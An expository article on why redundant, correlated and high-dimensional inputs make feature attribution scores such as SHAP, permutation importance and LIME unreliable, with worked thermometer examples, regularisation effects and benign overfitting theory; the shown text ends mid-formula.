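# How redundant and high-dimensional inputs make feature attributions unreliable

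## What a feature attribution measures, and what makes an input redundant

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining predictive models. A model is a function that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. For example, it might use an applicant's income, age and debts to predict the probability that they will default on a loan. An attribution method gives each feature a number, the attribution score, for its contribution to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the output as a vector with one entry per feature, which distributes credit or blame for the prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that such scores are used in lending, healthcare and public services to justify decisions to the people they affect. Overlapping features cause problems because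 two features with the same information can share the credit in infinitely many ways without changing the predictions. Very long lists of features cause other problems.

A local score describes a single prediction, such as one applicant's refusal, while a global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set. Some scores measure how the model's output changes, and others measure how much accuracy the model would lose without the input. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) warn against reading one of these two kinds as the other. For example, if a model predicts a lottery draw from the day's temperature, temperature has a large effect on its output but does not improve its accuracy, because the predictions are no better than chance.

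### Four families of methods

Gradient methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the prediction changes when that feature alone changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, a widely used version, averages this derivative along the straight line from a reference input (the baseline) to the input being explained. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

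Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Computing it requires a value function, which assigns an output when only some features are known. The marginal value function fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional value function fills them in according to how they vary with the known ones in the data. SHAP is the best-known group of methods for computing Shapley values.

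Removal and permutation methods remove a feature or shuffle its values, then measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In Breiman's 2001 version, the analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that its values no longer match the rest of their rows, and records the drop in accuracy. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes and criticises this method. Leave-one-covariate-out instead trains a new model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's.

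Local surrogate methods approximate the model near one input with a simpler model. LIME, the standard example, perturbs the input many times, collects the model's predictions, and fits a small linear model to them, giving the most weight to the perturbed inputs nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

Each family of methods requires a choice that the trained model does not determine: a baseline, a value function, a way of perturbing inputs, or a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Many of these choices matter little when features are independent but a great deal when they overlap. For example, the two value functions agree when features are independent.

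### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the true temperature, y. A linear model predicts y from their readings, x1 and x2, as w1·x1 + w2·x2. Because both readings equal y, the prediction is (w1 + w2)·y, which is exactly right whenever the weights add up to 1. The pairs of weights that meet this condition form a line. They include (1, 0), which ignores the second thermometer, (0.5, 0.5), which averages the two, and (3, −2), which triples the first reading and subtracts twice the second. As long as the thermometers agree, all these models make the same predictions.

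One way to score a feature in a linear model is to multiply its weight by its distance from the average. On a day of 21 degrees in a place where the average is 15, a temperature feature's score is its weight times 6. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that this score is the Shapley value under the marginal value function.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Prediction | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
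|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, −2) | 21 | 18 | −12 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 6, the gap between today's prediction and the average one. The data determine that sum but not how it is split between the two inputs. In the last row, warmth at the second thermometer appears to lower the forecast. This is true of the function, since raising x2 alone by one degree lowers the prediction by two, but x2 never changes alone in the data.

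### Copies, correlation and conditional redundancy

An exact copy is a feature that always equals another feature in the data, as with the thermometers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) writes this as a probability of 1 that the two agree. If one copy is converted to different units, the values are no longer equal, but the features still overlap completely. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the Fahrenheit value is always 1.8 times the Celsius value plus 32.

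Correlated features share information, so that one partly predicts the other. Sengupta and colleagues, like *MCIR* (2026), model the passage from unrelated features to copies with a single dial α:

x2 = α·x1 + √(1 − α²)·Z

Here Z is noise independent of x1. If x1 and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, then so does x2, and its correlation with x1 is α. The features are independent at α = 0, and x2 is an exact copy of x1 at α = 1. For a second thermometer in a slightly draughty corner, α might be 0.9.

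Pairwise correlation is too narrow a test for overlap, however. *Toward better feature weighting algorithms* (2015) argues that a definition must also cover a feature that is redundant with a set of others. Kumar and colleagues give an example with an engineered feature. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal variables, and let x3 be their product. The correlation of x3 with either one is zero, but x1 and x2 together determine x3 exactly.

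A feature is conditionally redundant if it adds no information about the target once the other features are known, even if it is informative alone. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, y equals x1, and x2 is x1 plus a little noise. By itself, x2 predicts y well, but once x1 is known, x2 adds only noise.

Redundancy differs from correlation because it is defined relative to the target. For example, if the target is the true temperature and two thermometers measure it with independent errors of equal variance, their readings are correlated. Neither reading is redundant, though, because their average has half the error variance of either one alone.

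A redundant feature can still receive a nonzero score. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, consider a chain in which X1 feeds X2, X2 feeds X3, and X3 feeds the target, with fresh noise of variance 1 at each step. Knowing X1 alone removes 1 unit of squared error, X2 alone 2 units, and X3 alone 3. Once X3 is known, the other two remove nothing more, so X1 is conditionally redundant. Its Shapley value is still 1/3, because the Shapley value averages over all orders in which the features can be added, and X1 comes before both X2 and X3 in a third of them.

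If two thermometers are exact copies, each is redundant given the other, but once one is removed, the other is indispensable. *Theoretical Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2016) shows that, of two interchangeable features, the redundant one is whichever the analyst left out of the chosen set. *MCIR* similarly concludes for attribution that, at α = 1, statistical dependence alone cannot identify either feature as the original. Picking a representative requires a rule that deliberately treats the features unequally, a joint score for the group, or knowledge from outside the data.

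### Unused directions

A direction in input space is a way of changing several features at once. It is unused if the data do not vary along it, which means that some weighted sum of the features has the same value in every row. For the thermometers this sum is x1 − x2, which is always zero. In a plot of one reading against the other, every day lies on the diagonal. Changes in the weather move the readings along the diagonal, and the direction across it is unused because the two readings never differ.

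Because x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, adding c·(x1 − x2) to a model changes none of its predictions there, but it changes the weights from (w1, w2) to (w1 + c, w2 − c). Starting from (1, 0), c = −0.5 gives the averaging model and c = 2 gives (3, −2). The weights of any two perfect linear models differ by a multiple of the unused direction, (1, −1).

The connection holds in general. If k columns are copies of one another, they create k − 1 unused directions. Conversely, if a weighted sum of features is constant and feature j has a non-zero weight in it, we can solve for feature j exactly in terms of the others (or find that it is constant), so it adds no information once they are known. Duplicated columns and data on a low-dimensional subspace are thus the same phenomenon in different coordinates. For example, replacing the duplicates x1 and x2 with their average and their difference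 gives one informative column and one column of zeros.

The subspace can be curved. If x3 = x1·x2, the data lie on a curved surface in three-dimensional space, called a data manifold. The data vary along every fixed direction, but at every point some direction leads off the surface.

When two features are near-copies, the data vary little in the direction where the features differ. For two features of variance 1 and correlation α, the variance is 1 + α along the diagonal, where they rise together, and 1 − α across it. At α = 0.9, these variances are 1.9 and 0.1. The data then only weakly constrain how a model splits weight between the features, and small chance variations in the sample can shift the split. Ewald and colleagues found this in a simulation with 10,000 observations, 70% of them used for training. Two of the five features, x1 and its very slightly noisy copy x2, had no connection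 with the target. Yet the fitted linear model, which explained 99.66% of the variance in the test data, contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. This term cancels when the two features agree. Shuffling one of them broke that agreement, so permutation importance credited both.

### Redundancy, irrelevance and interaction

A feature may add nothing because other features already carry its information about the target, or because it has none. A feature may also look useless alone but be essential when combined with others, which is called interaction. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) separates these cases by splitting the information that two features give about a target into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide redundantly, and what they provide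 only jointly.

| Case, with x1 a fair coin | Information from x2 alone | Information x2 adds to x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: y = x1, and x2 copies x1 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Irrelevance: y = x1, and x2 is an unrelated coin | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction: y is 1 if exactly one of two independent coins shows heads | 0 | 1 bit |
| Separate contributions: y records both of two independent coins | 1 bit | 1 bit |

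A score that tracks only the right-hand column gives a copy and an irrelevant coin the same value, and one that tracks only the middle column does the same for the irrelevant coin and the interacting one. Real features mix these cases, and then even both columns together are not enough to separate them. Wollstadt and colleagues note that redundant and joint information can cancel, so that a feature is exactly as informative with its partner as without it even though the two overlap and interact. Classical information theory has too few equations to determine the four parts, so researchers have to add a definition for one of them, and there are several competing definitions.

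Overlap and interaction are also separate causes of disagreement between explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) examines the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, in which x4 interacts with no other feature. Methods can still give x4 different attributions, only because it depends statistically on other features.

### Two questions behind one score

With weights (1, 0), the right score for x2 depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures which features the model uses, x2 should get zero, because changing the second reading never changes a prediction. If it measures which features carry information about the target, x2 should get as much as x1, because either reading alone gives the temperature exactly. Chen and colleagues call the first aim "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

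They show the difference using health-survey records of 25,535 people. Their linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The Shapley value of body mass index is zero with the marginal value function. With the conditional value function it is nonzero, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses, and the relative importance of the other features falls.

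Researchers disagree about whether that credit is an error. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Otherwise, they argue, an auditor who has kept a sensitive feature out of a model may wrongly conclude that the model responds to it. Kumar and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a model can act on a sensitive feature through a proxy, as in redlining, and a score that measures only direct use will miss this.

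Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose of the explanation, and they support each with an experiment. For a loan model, they set each applicant's features to the average, in order of importance. The ranking from marginal values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than the ranking from conditional values. They also simulated a drug response from 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result is not very surprising, because the experiment measured the model's own output, which is what marginal values describe, though it does fit what a refused applicant needs to know.

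Asking whether an input is informative can mean two things. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease may want to know which of them are associated with it, or whether a particular test is still necessary given the rest. A second thermometer that duplicates the first is perfectly informative about the temperature but adds nothing once the first has been read, so no single score can answer both questions. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, accordingly treat shared information as redundancy to remove when selecting features, and as signal to attribute to features when interpreting.

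### Model, definition, estimation

A misleading attribution score can come from the trained model, the definition of the score, or error in estimating it, and the remedy depends on which.

The model is the source of the unreliability when training has settled on one of many equally good functions. Scores of 6 and 0 correctly describe the function with weights (1, 0). They mislead only a reader who takes them as facts about the thermometers, because a second training run might end at (0, 1).

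The definition makes an attribution unreliable when the score is computed exactly but measures something other than what the user wants to know. For the same weights (1, 0), the conditional value function gives 3 and 3 where the marginal one gives 6 and 0, with no computational error in either. Ewald and colleagues report a practical example with a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals and explains 90% of the variance in test data. Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out share four of their top six features but rank them differently.

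When a method relies on sampling, estimation error can make its attributions unreliable. Suppose the temperature is normally distributed with variance 1, and we replace x1 with fresh random draws in the model (1, 0). The expected squared error rises from 0 to exactly 2, but an estimate from 100 rows will typically be off by about 0.28. Hwang and colleagues show how much estimates can vary, using a credit model that confidently refuses an applicant. Two runs of one SHAP estimator, on the same trained model and applicant, gave top-three lists of reasons with no feature in common.

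*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates the error due to the model from the error due to estimation. It does this for partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, rather than for attribution scores. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) makes a similar division for permutation importance and SHAP. The variance from sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number n of evaluation rows grows, but the variance from differences between trained models does not. In the thermometer case, the curve for x1 has slope w1, so the perfect models have different curves however much evaluation data is used. Neither paper includes a term for the choice of definition, because both take the quantity to be estimated as given.

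Changing how an attribution is estimated can unintentionally change what is being estimated. SHAP estimators fill in missing features from a background sample of the data, which is often compressed into a few cluster centres to save time. Hwang and colleagues found that this compression makes repeated runs more consistent, but that the resulting scores can differ sharply from those based on the full data. The compressed background defines a different value function, so the scores no longer estimate attributions for the original one.

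## Why models predict well with redundant inputs

A model's accuracy depends only on its predictions, and with redundant inputs, many different sets of weights give the same predictions. Suppose each feature is measured from its average and the data never vary along some direction. Adding any multiple of that direction to a linear model's weights then leaves every prediction unchanged. This also holds for new examples with the same redundancy, so the models are equally accurate on test data. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable because no amount of data of this kind can determine them.

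Any set of weights is the sum of a part that affects the predictions and a part along the unused directions. Every perfect thermometer model has the same first part, (0.5, 0.5), which determines its predictions. The models differ only in the second part, a multiple of (1, −1), which doesn't affect accuracy but does enter any attribution score computed from the weights. Nonlinear models can also differ in ways that don't affect their predictions. If x3 always equals x1·x2, adding any multiple of x3 − x1·x2 to a model's output leaves its predictions on real data unchanged.

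### How training chooses among equivalent weights

Since accuracy does not settle the split, some other part of the training procedure has to. Often this is a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus L times the sum of the squared weights, where L is a number the analyst chooses. Suppose that k features are exact copies of one signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the target equals this signal. If the weights add up to S, ridge regression minimises

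(1 − S)² + L·(w1² + … + wk²).

For a given S, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal. If each weight is w, setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − k·w = L·w, so w = 1/(k + L). The results for L = 0.1 are below.

| Copies | Weight of each | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.999 |

Adding copies brings the sum of the weights closer to the ideal value of 1, because spreading a total weight of S over k copies reduces the penalty from L·S² to L·S²/k. The model with ten copies therefore fits better than the model with one, although each of its weights is only about a ninth as large. This shrinking of individual weights, called dilution, can reverse a ranking. If the target also contained 0.2 times a second, independent feature of variance 1, ridge regression would give that feature a weight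 of 0.18. The feature would rank above each of the ten copies, even though the signal they share accounts for 25 times as much of the target's variance.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. For copies with non-negative weights, that sum is S, so the quantity to minimise is (1 − S)² + L·S however the weights are split. Its minimum is at S = 1 − L/2, or 0.95 for L = 0.1, whether there is one copy or ten. With two copies, (0.95, 0) and (0.475, 0.475) are equally good solutions. Weights of opposite sign, such as (3, −2), have a larger penalty for the same S. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves in general that any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge, gives exact copies equal weights, while the lasso allows every split that keeps their signs the same.

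The algorithm then determines which lasso solution the analyst gets. Coordinate descent, a common choice, adjusts one weight at a time. Starting with both weights at zero, it first raises w1 to 0.95. The remaining error is then too small to justify the penalty on any increase in w2, which stays at zero. If the algorithm adjusts w2 first, the result is (0, 0.95). In lecture notes for a University of Iowa course on high-dimensional data, Breheny calls this dependence on feature order "rather undesirable".

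*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the lasso solution is unique with probability one when the features come from a continuous distribution, however many features and examples there are. Exact copies don't meet this condition, but two real thermometers with slightly different readings would. A unique solution can still be arbitrary. Zou and Hastie point out that with two features, the difference between the lasso weights depends on the angle between the target and x1 − x2. This angle can stay well away from 90 degrees even as the correlation between the features approaches 1, so a tiny discrepancy between near-copies can decide which of them gets the weight. They describe the lasso as tending to select one feature from a highly correlated group without regard to which. The lasso also selects at most as many features as there are examples. In a gene-expression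 study with thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, most genes in a large group that work together would therefore have to get a weight of zero.

Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty, which makes the weights of near-copies similar. Before a final rescaling, the weights of two features with correlation ρ differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ times the sum of the absolute target values, where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. At ρ = 0.99 this factor is 0.14 for λ = 1 but 1.4 for λ = 0.1, so a weak penalty does little to guarantee similar weights. Their proof requires the two weights to have the same sign. *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) removes this restriction.

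Models that use different inputs may have almost the same accuracy. *Modelling of the breadth of expression from promoter architectures* cites an earlier comparison on lung-cancer data, in which a lasso classifier used fewer genes than a ridge classifier but predicted about as well.

Training also favours some solutions even without a penalty. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Two exact copies of an input receive identical changes, so w1 − w2 keeps its initial value. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.4, −0.2), it ends at (0.8, 0.2), with the same difference of 0.6. A ridge penalty would gradually shrink that difference to zero. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) relies on the same fact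 for neural networks, whose first-layer weights keep their random initial values along directions orthogonal to the training data.

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) state that gradient descent on a linear model, when started from zero, converges to the minimum-norm solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the training data best. Gradient descent reaches it because each step adds a weighted sum of the data rows to the weights, so the weights never acquire a component orthogonal to every row.

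Other optimisers can minimise other quantities. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026), the widely used optimiser Adam in various regimes reaches the solution whose largest absolute weight is smallest. For two copies on the same scale, this is again (0.5, 0.5), but the choice of optimiser affects the weights when the scales differ. Suppose a model predicts the temperature in Celsius from one Celsius and one Fahrenheit reading, each with its average subtracted. The Fahrenheit value is then 1.8 times the Celsius value, and the model predicts perfectly whenever the Celsius weight plus 1.8 times the Fahrenheit weight equals 1.

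| Quantity minimised | Celsius weight | Fahrenheit weight | Share of prediction from Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0.556 | 100% |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.236 | 0.425 | 76% |
| Largest absolute weight | 0.357 | 0.357 | 64% |

All three models make the same predictions. The Fahrenheit reading gets more credit in each only because its numbers are larger. This difference disappears if the analyst first scales both features to the same variance.

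### Few dimensions behind many inputs

Real data sets rarely contain exact copies, but they often vary mainly in a small number of directions. Principal component analysis measures this by finding the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. Melamed and colleagues applied it to two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

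| Data set | Values per image | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

Most of the variation in a CIFAR-10 image therefore lies in about 3% of the available directions. These counts can overstate the true dimension if the data lie on a curved surface, since principal component analysis only finds flat subspaces. The other directions may still help to tell a cat from a dog, because variance only measures how much the images differ along a direction.

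A low dimension helps because the difficulty of fitting a linear model depends on the number of directions in which the inputs vary, and columns that are linear combinations of others add no new directions. For large data sets with fewer features than examples, Hastie and colleagues give the error of ordinary least squares, beyond the unavoidable noise, as σ²·γ/(1 − γ), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target and γ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. Only directions with non-zero variance count towards γ. With 1,000 examples and 100 such directions, γ is 0.1 and the extra error is 0.11σ², whether the table has 100 columns or 10,000. If 900 independent features varied, the extra error would be 9σ².

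Trained neural networks also make much more similar predictions than their varied designs would suggest. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and random starting weights. They recorded predictions on the training images at about 70 points in each run, which gave 151,407 models in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between the models, and 50 captured 98%. Accuracy still varied, with median test error ranging from 9.6% for a large residual network to 39.7% for a fully connected one. The study measured only predictions, so it does not show how differently the networks weighted their inputs.

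### More inputs than examples

A separate problem arises when a model has more inputs than training examples. With p inputs and n examples, at least p − n directions do not vary in the training sample because there are too few examples. New examples may well vary along these directions, so the argument from unused directions no longer guarantees accuracy. The model can also fit the training targets exactly, including their random noise. Large neural networks often fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, even though textbooks traditionally treat such a fit as a sign that a model will predict badly. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

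Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when it happens for the minimum-norm solution. They list the variances of the data along the principal directions from largest to smallest, λ1, λ2 and so on, and define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

r_k = (sum of λi for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λi for i > k)² / (sum of λi² for i > k)

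If m directions remain after the first k and all have the same variance, r_k and R_k both equal m. If one direction dominates, both are close to 1. The theorem divides the directions at k*, the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds an error of σ²·(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). Overfitting is benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all approach zero as the sample grows, where the condition on r_0/n keeps the estimate of the signal accurate. In practice, benign overfitting requires a few strong directions that carry the signal and far more weak directions than examples.

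Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples whose inputs have 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Then r_0 is 20, k* is 10 (unless the theorem's unspecified constant is above 100) and R_{k*} is 100,000, so the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The model fits the noise in the training targets by spreading small weights over the 100,000 weak directions. On a new example, these weights multiply small values unrelated to the training noise, and their contributions largely cancel. By contrast, Bartlett and colleagues show that the extra error does not vanish, however large the sample, if there are exactly as many directions as examples and all have the same variance.

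Near-copies of an input can help meet these conditions, because each small difference between them adds a weak direction. Exact copies don't help, because the differences between them have zero variance and add nothing to R. In one of Bartlett and colleagues' examples, the variances fall off exponentially and each input has a little independent noise added. Overfitting is benign here if the number of inputs grows faster than the number of examples and the total variance of the added noise is small relative to the sample size, though not exponentially small. The conditions are much harder to meet when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution. If the k-th variance is then 1/k^α, up to a logarithmic factor, α must be exactly 1.

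Hastie and colleagues study the case where the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion, and their results show why redundancy matters. They first take independent inputs of equal variance, all of which may contribute to the target. Past the point where γ = 1, the extra error is

r²·(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1),

where r² is the variance of the signal. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the error is 1 at γ = 0.5, rises without limit as γ approaches 1, and falls to a second low of about 3.5 at γ = 1.8. It then climbs back towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts the average. With unrelated inputs, then, having more inputs than examples is survivable but never the best option.

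Redundant inputs can improve predictions when they are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. In Hastie and colleagues' latent-space model, a few hidden variables determine the target, and each input is a weighted sum of them plus independent noise, with as much noise as signal. Once there are more inputs than examples, adding inputs steadily reduces the error because the noise averages out. Their formulas also give the best linear model an analyst could find with unlimited data. Suppose 20 hidden variables fully determine a target with variance 1. With 20 inputs, the best model leaves half of the variance unexplained and has a typical weight of 0.11. With 2,000 inputs, it leaves 1% unexplained and has a typical weight of 0.002. The redundancy makes the model more accurate but also makes each input look negligible, and more training data would not change this.

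The theorems in both papers assume that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent variables. Hastie and colleagues' results for the minimum-norm solution also require at least some minimum variance in every direction. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly during training.

Later work extends the theory to solutions that minimise quantities other than the sum of squared weights. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for any norm, which again require few high-variance directions and a large effective dimension among the rest. According to Barzilai and Shamir, earlier results of this type were essentially limited to normally distributed inputs. They prove that benign overfitting also occurs for a much wider class of distributions, for every p-norm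 except the sum of absolute weights. Benign overfitting can fail for that norm when each input is +a or −a with equal probability, because the extra error can grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. The same method works for normally distributed inputs under suitable conditions. The new theorems assume independent inputs, which limits their relevance to overlapping features. Rotating correlated inputs into uncorrelated ones leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, but not the other norms.

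### When the redundancy breaks

Everything said so far about accuracy assumes that new data resemble the training data. Suppose that after training, the second thermometer develops a fault that adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance s² to its readings. The prediction then changes by w2 times the noise, and the expected squared error rises by w2²·s². The table also shows what happens if the first thermometer fails instead, or if both fail independently.

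| Weights (w1, w2) | Noise in x2 | Noise in x1 | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | s² | s² |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25·s² | 0.25·s² | 0.5·s² |
| (3, −2) | 4·s² | 9·s² | 13·s² |

Before a thermometer fails, no test on ordinary data can distinguish these models. Even a fault that isn't random can make their predictions differ. For example, if the second thermometer sticks at 15 degrees on a day when the temperature is 21 degrees, the three models predict 21, 18 and 33.

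Which model is safest depends on which thermometer fails, and the training data don't show which one will. Equal weights have the smallest worst-case error when only one thermometer fails, and the smallest error when both become equally noisy. In the second case, the added error is s²·(w1² + w2²), which is the ridge penalty with L = s². Ridge regression therefore chooses the weights that would be best if every input were about to gain a little independent noise. This is a reason to prefer it for redundant inputs even when the penalty doesn't improve accuracy on ordinary test data. It protects less against a fault that affects all the copies together, such as direct sunlight on both thermometers.

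This kind of problem is usually called underspecification, the term used in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if several different models fit the data and meet the accuracy target equally well. Held-out test data do not help to choose between the thermometer models, because they contain the same redundancy as the training data. The analyst has to break the redundancy, for example by adding noise to one input at a time, or collect data from conditions in which the inputs no longer vary together. Models that predict about equally well form a Rashomon set, and their attribution scores can differ as much as their weights.

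An attribution score that looks absurd may therefore still be a useful warning. The marginal scores of 18 and −12 for the model (3, −2) correctly reflect its sensitivity to any disagreement between the two readings. The conditional value function depends only on predictions for readings that occur in the data, so it gives 3 and 3 for all three models, and these scores can't be used to tell which models will fail when a thermometer fails.

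## How Shapley values divide credit among correlated features

Game theorists first used Shapley values to divide a team's earnings among members whose contributions overlap. To explain a prediction, an analyst treats the features as the team and the prediction as the earnings. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is the value function. The difference v(S and i) − v(S) is the change in output when feature i joins S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all possible orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With two features the formula reduces to

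φ1 = ½·[v(1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that no other formula combines:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if adding either one to any set changes the value by the same amount.
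- Dummy player: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

These axioms determine how to divide v but not how to choose it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the axioms also apply to v rather than to the model. They discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which the model is x1 + x2 and each feature is independently either 1 or 2. Suppose x1 equals 2 in 90% of rows and x2 in 50%. When both equal 2, their scores are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues consider it reasonable because x2 is further from its average and so moves the prediction further from the average prediction.

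### Filling in the unknown features

If R stands for the features outside S, the two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS]

E is an average over the data, small letters are the values in the row being explained, and capitals are values that vary. The marginal version draws the remaining features together from random rows, which keeps the dependence among them but breaks their link with the known features. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known features. Suppose the thermometer model has weights (1, 0), the average temperature is 15 degrees, the day being explained is 21 degrees, and only the second reading is known. The marginal value is then 15 and the conditional value is 21.

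The name "SHAP value" is used for both the conditional and marginal versions. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional version, but their Kernel SHAP algorithm computes the marginal version because it draws the missing features independently of the known ones. Even recent papers mix up the labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the work of Aas and colleagues as interventional (marginal), although they describe their method as the observational (conditional) alternative.

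### Two correlated inputs, one of them unused

The difference can be calculated exactly for a model that uses only one of two correlated features. Let f = x1, where x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | r·x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The columns differ only where x2 is known and x1 is not. The conditional value there is the average of x1 among cases with the given x2, which is r·x2 for these distributions. It is a special case of a standard formula that Aas and colleagues use for normally distributed features:

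mean of XR given xS = μR + ΣRS·ΣSS⁻¹·(xS − μS)

The μ terms are averages, ΣRS contains the covariances between the unknown and known features, and ΣSS contains those among the known features. If there is one known and one unknown feature, each with variance 1, ΣRS is r and ΣSS is 1.

Substituting the table's values into the two-feature formula gives the marginal scores (x1, 0). The conditional scores are

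φ1 = ½·x1 + ½·(x1 − r·x2) = x1 − r·x2/2

φ2 = ½·r·x2 + ½·(x1 − x1) = r·x2/2

| Inputs, with r = 0.8 | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 1, 0 | 1.4, −0.4 |

In the second row, x1 gets more credit than the whole prediction. If x2 comes first, its value of −1 lowers the expected output to −0.8, and learning x1 then raises it by 1.8. If x1 comes first, it raises the output by 1 and x2 changes nothing. Averaging 1.8 and 1 gives x1 a credit of 1.4. Such rows are rare, because at this correlation x2 = −1 is three standard deviations below its expected value when x1 = 1.

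The unused feature can also score highly across a whole data set. The standard deviation of its conditional score is r/2, compared with √(1 − 0.75r²) for x1. At r = 0.8 these are 0.40 and 0.72, so the unused feature's scores are typically more than half as large as the used feature's. The dummy-player axiom still holds, because x2 changes the conditional v, but Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy axiom, which applies to the model itself, fails.

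For a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2, the same calculation shows that the conditional version transfers

r·(w1·x2 − w2·x1)/2

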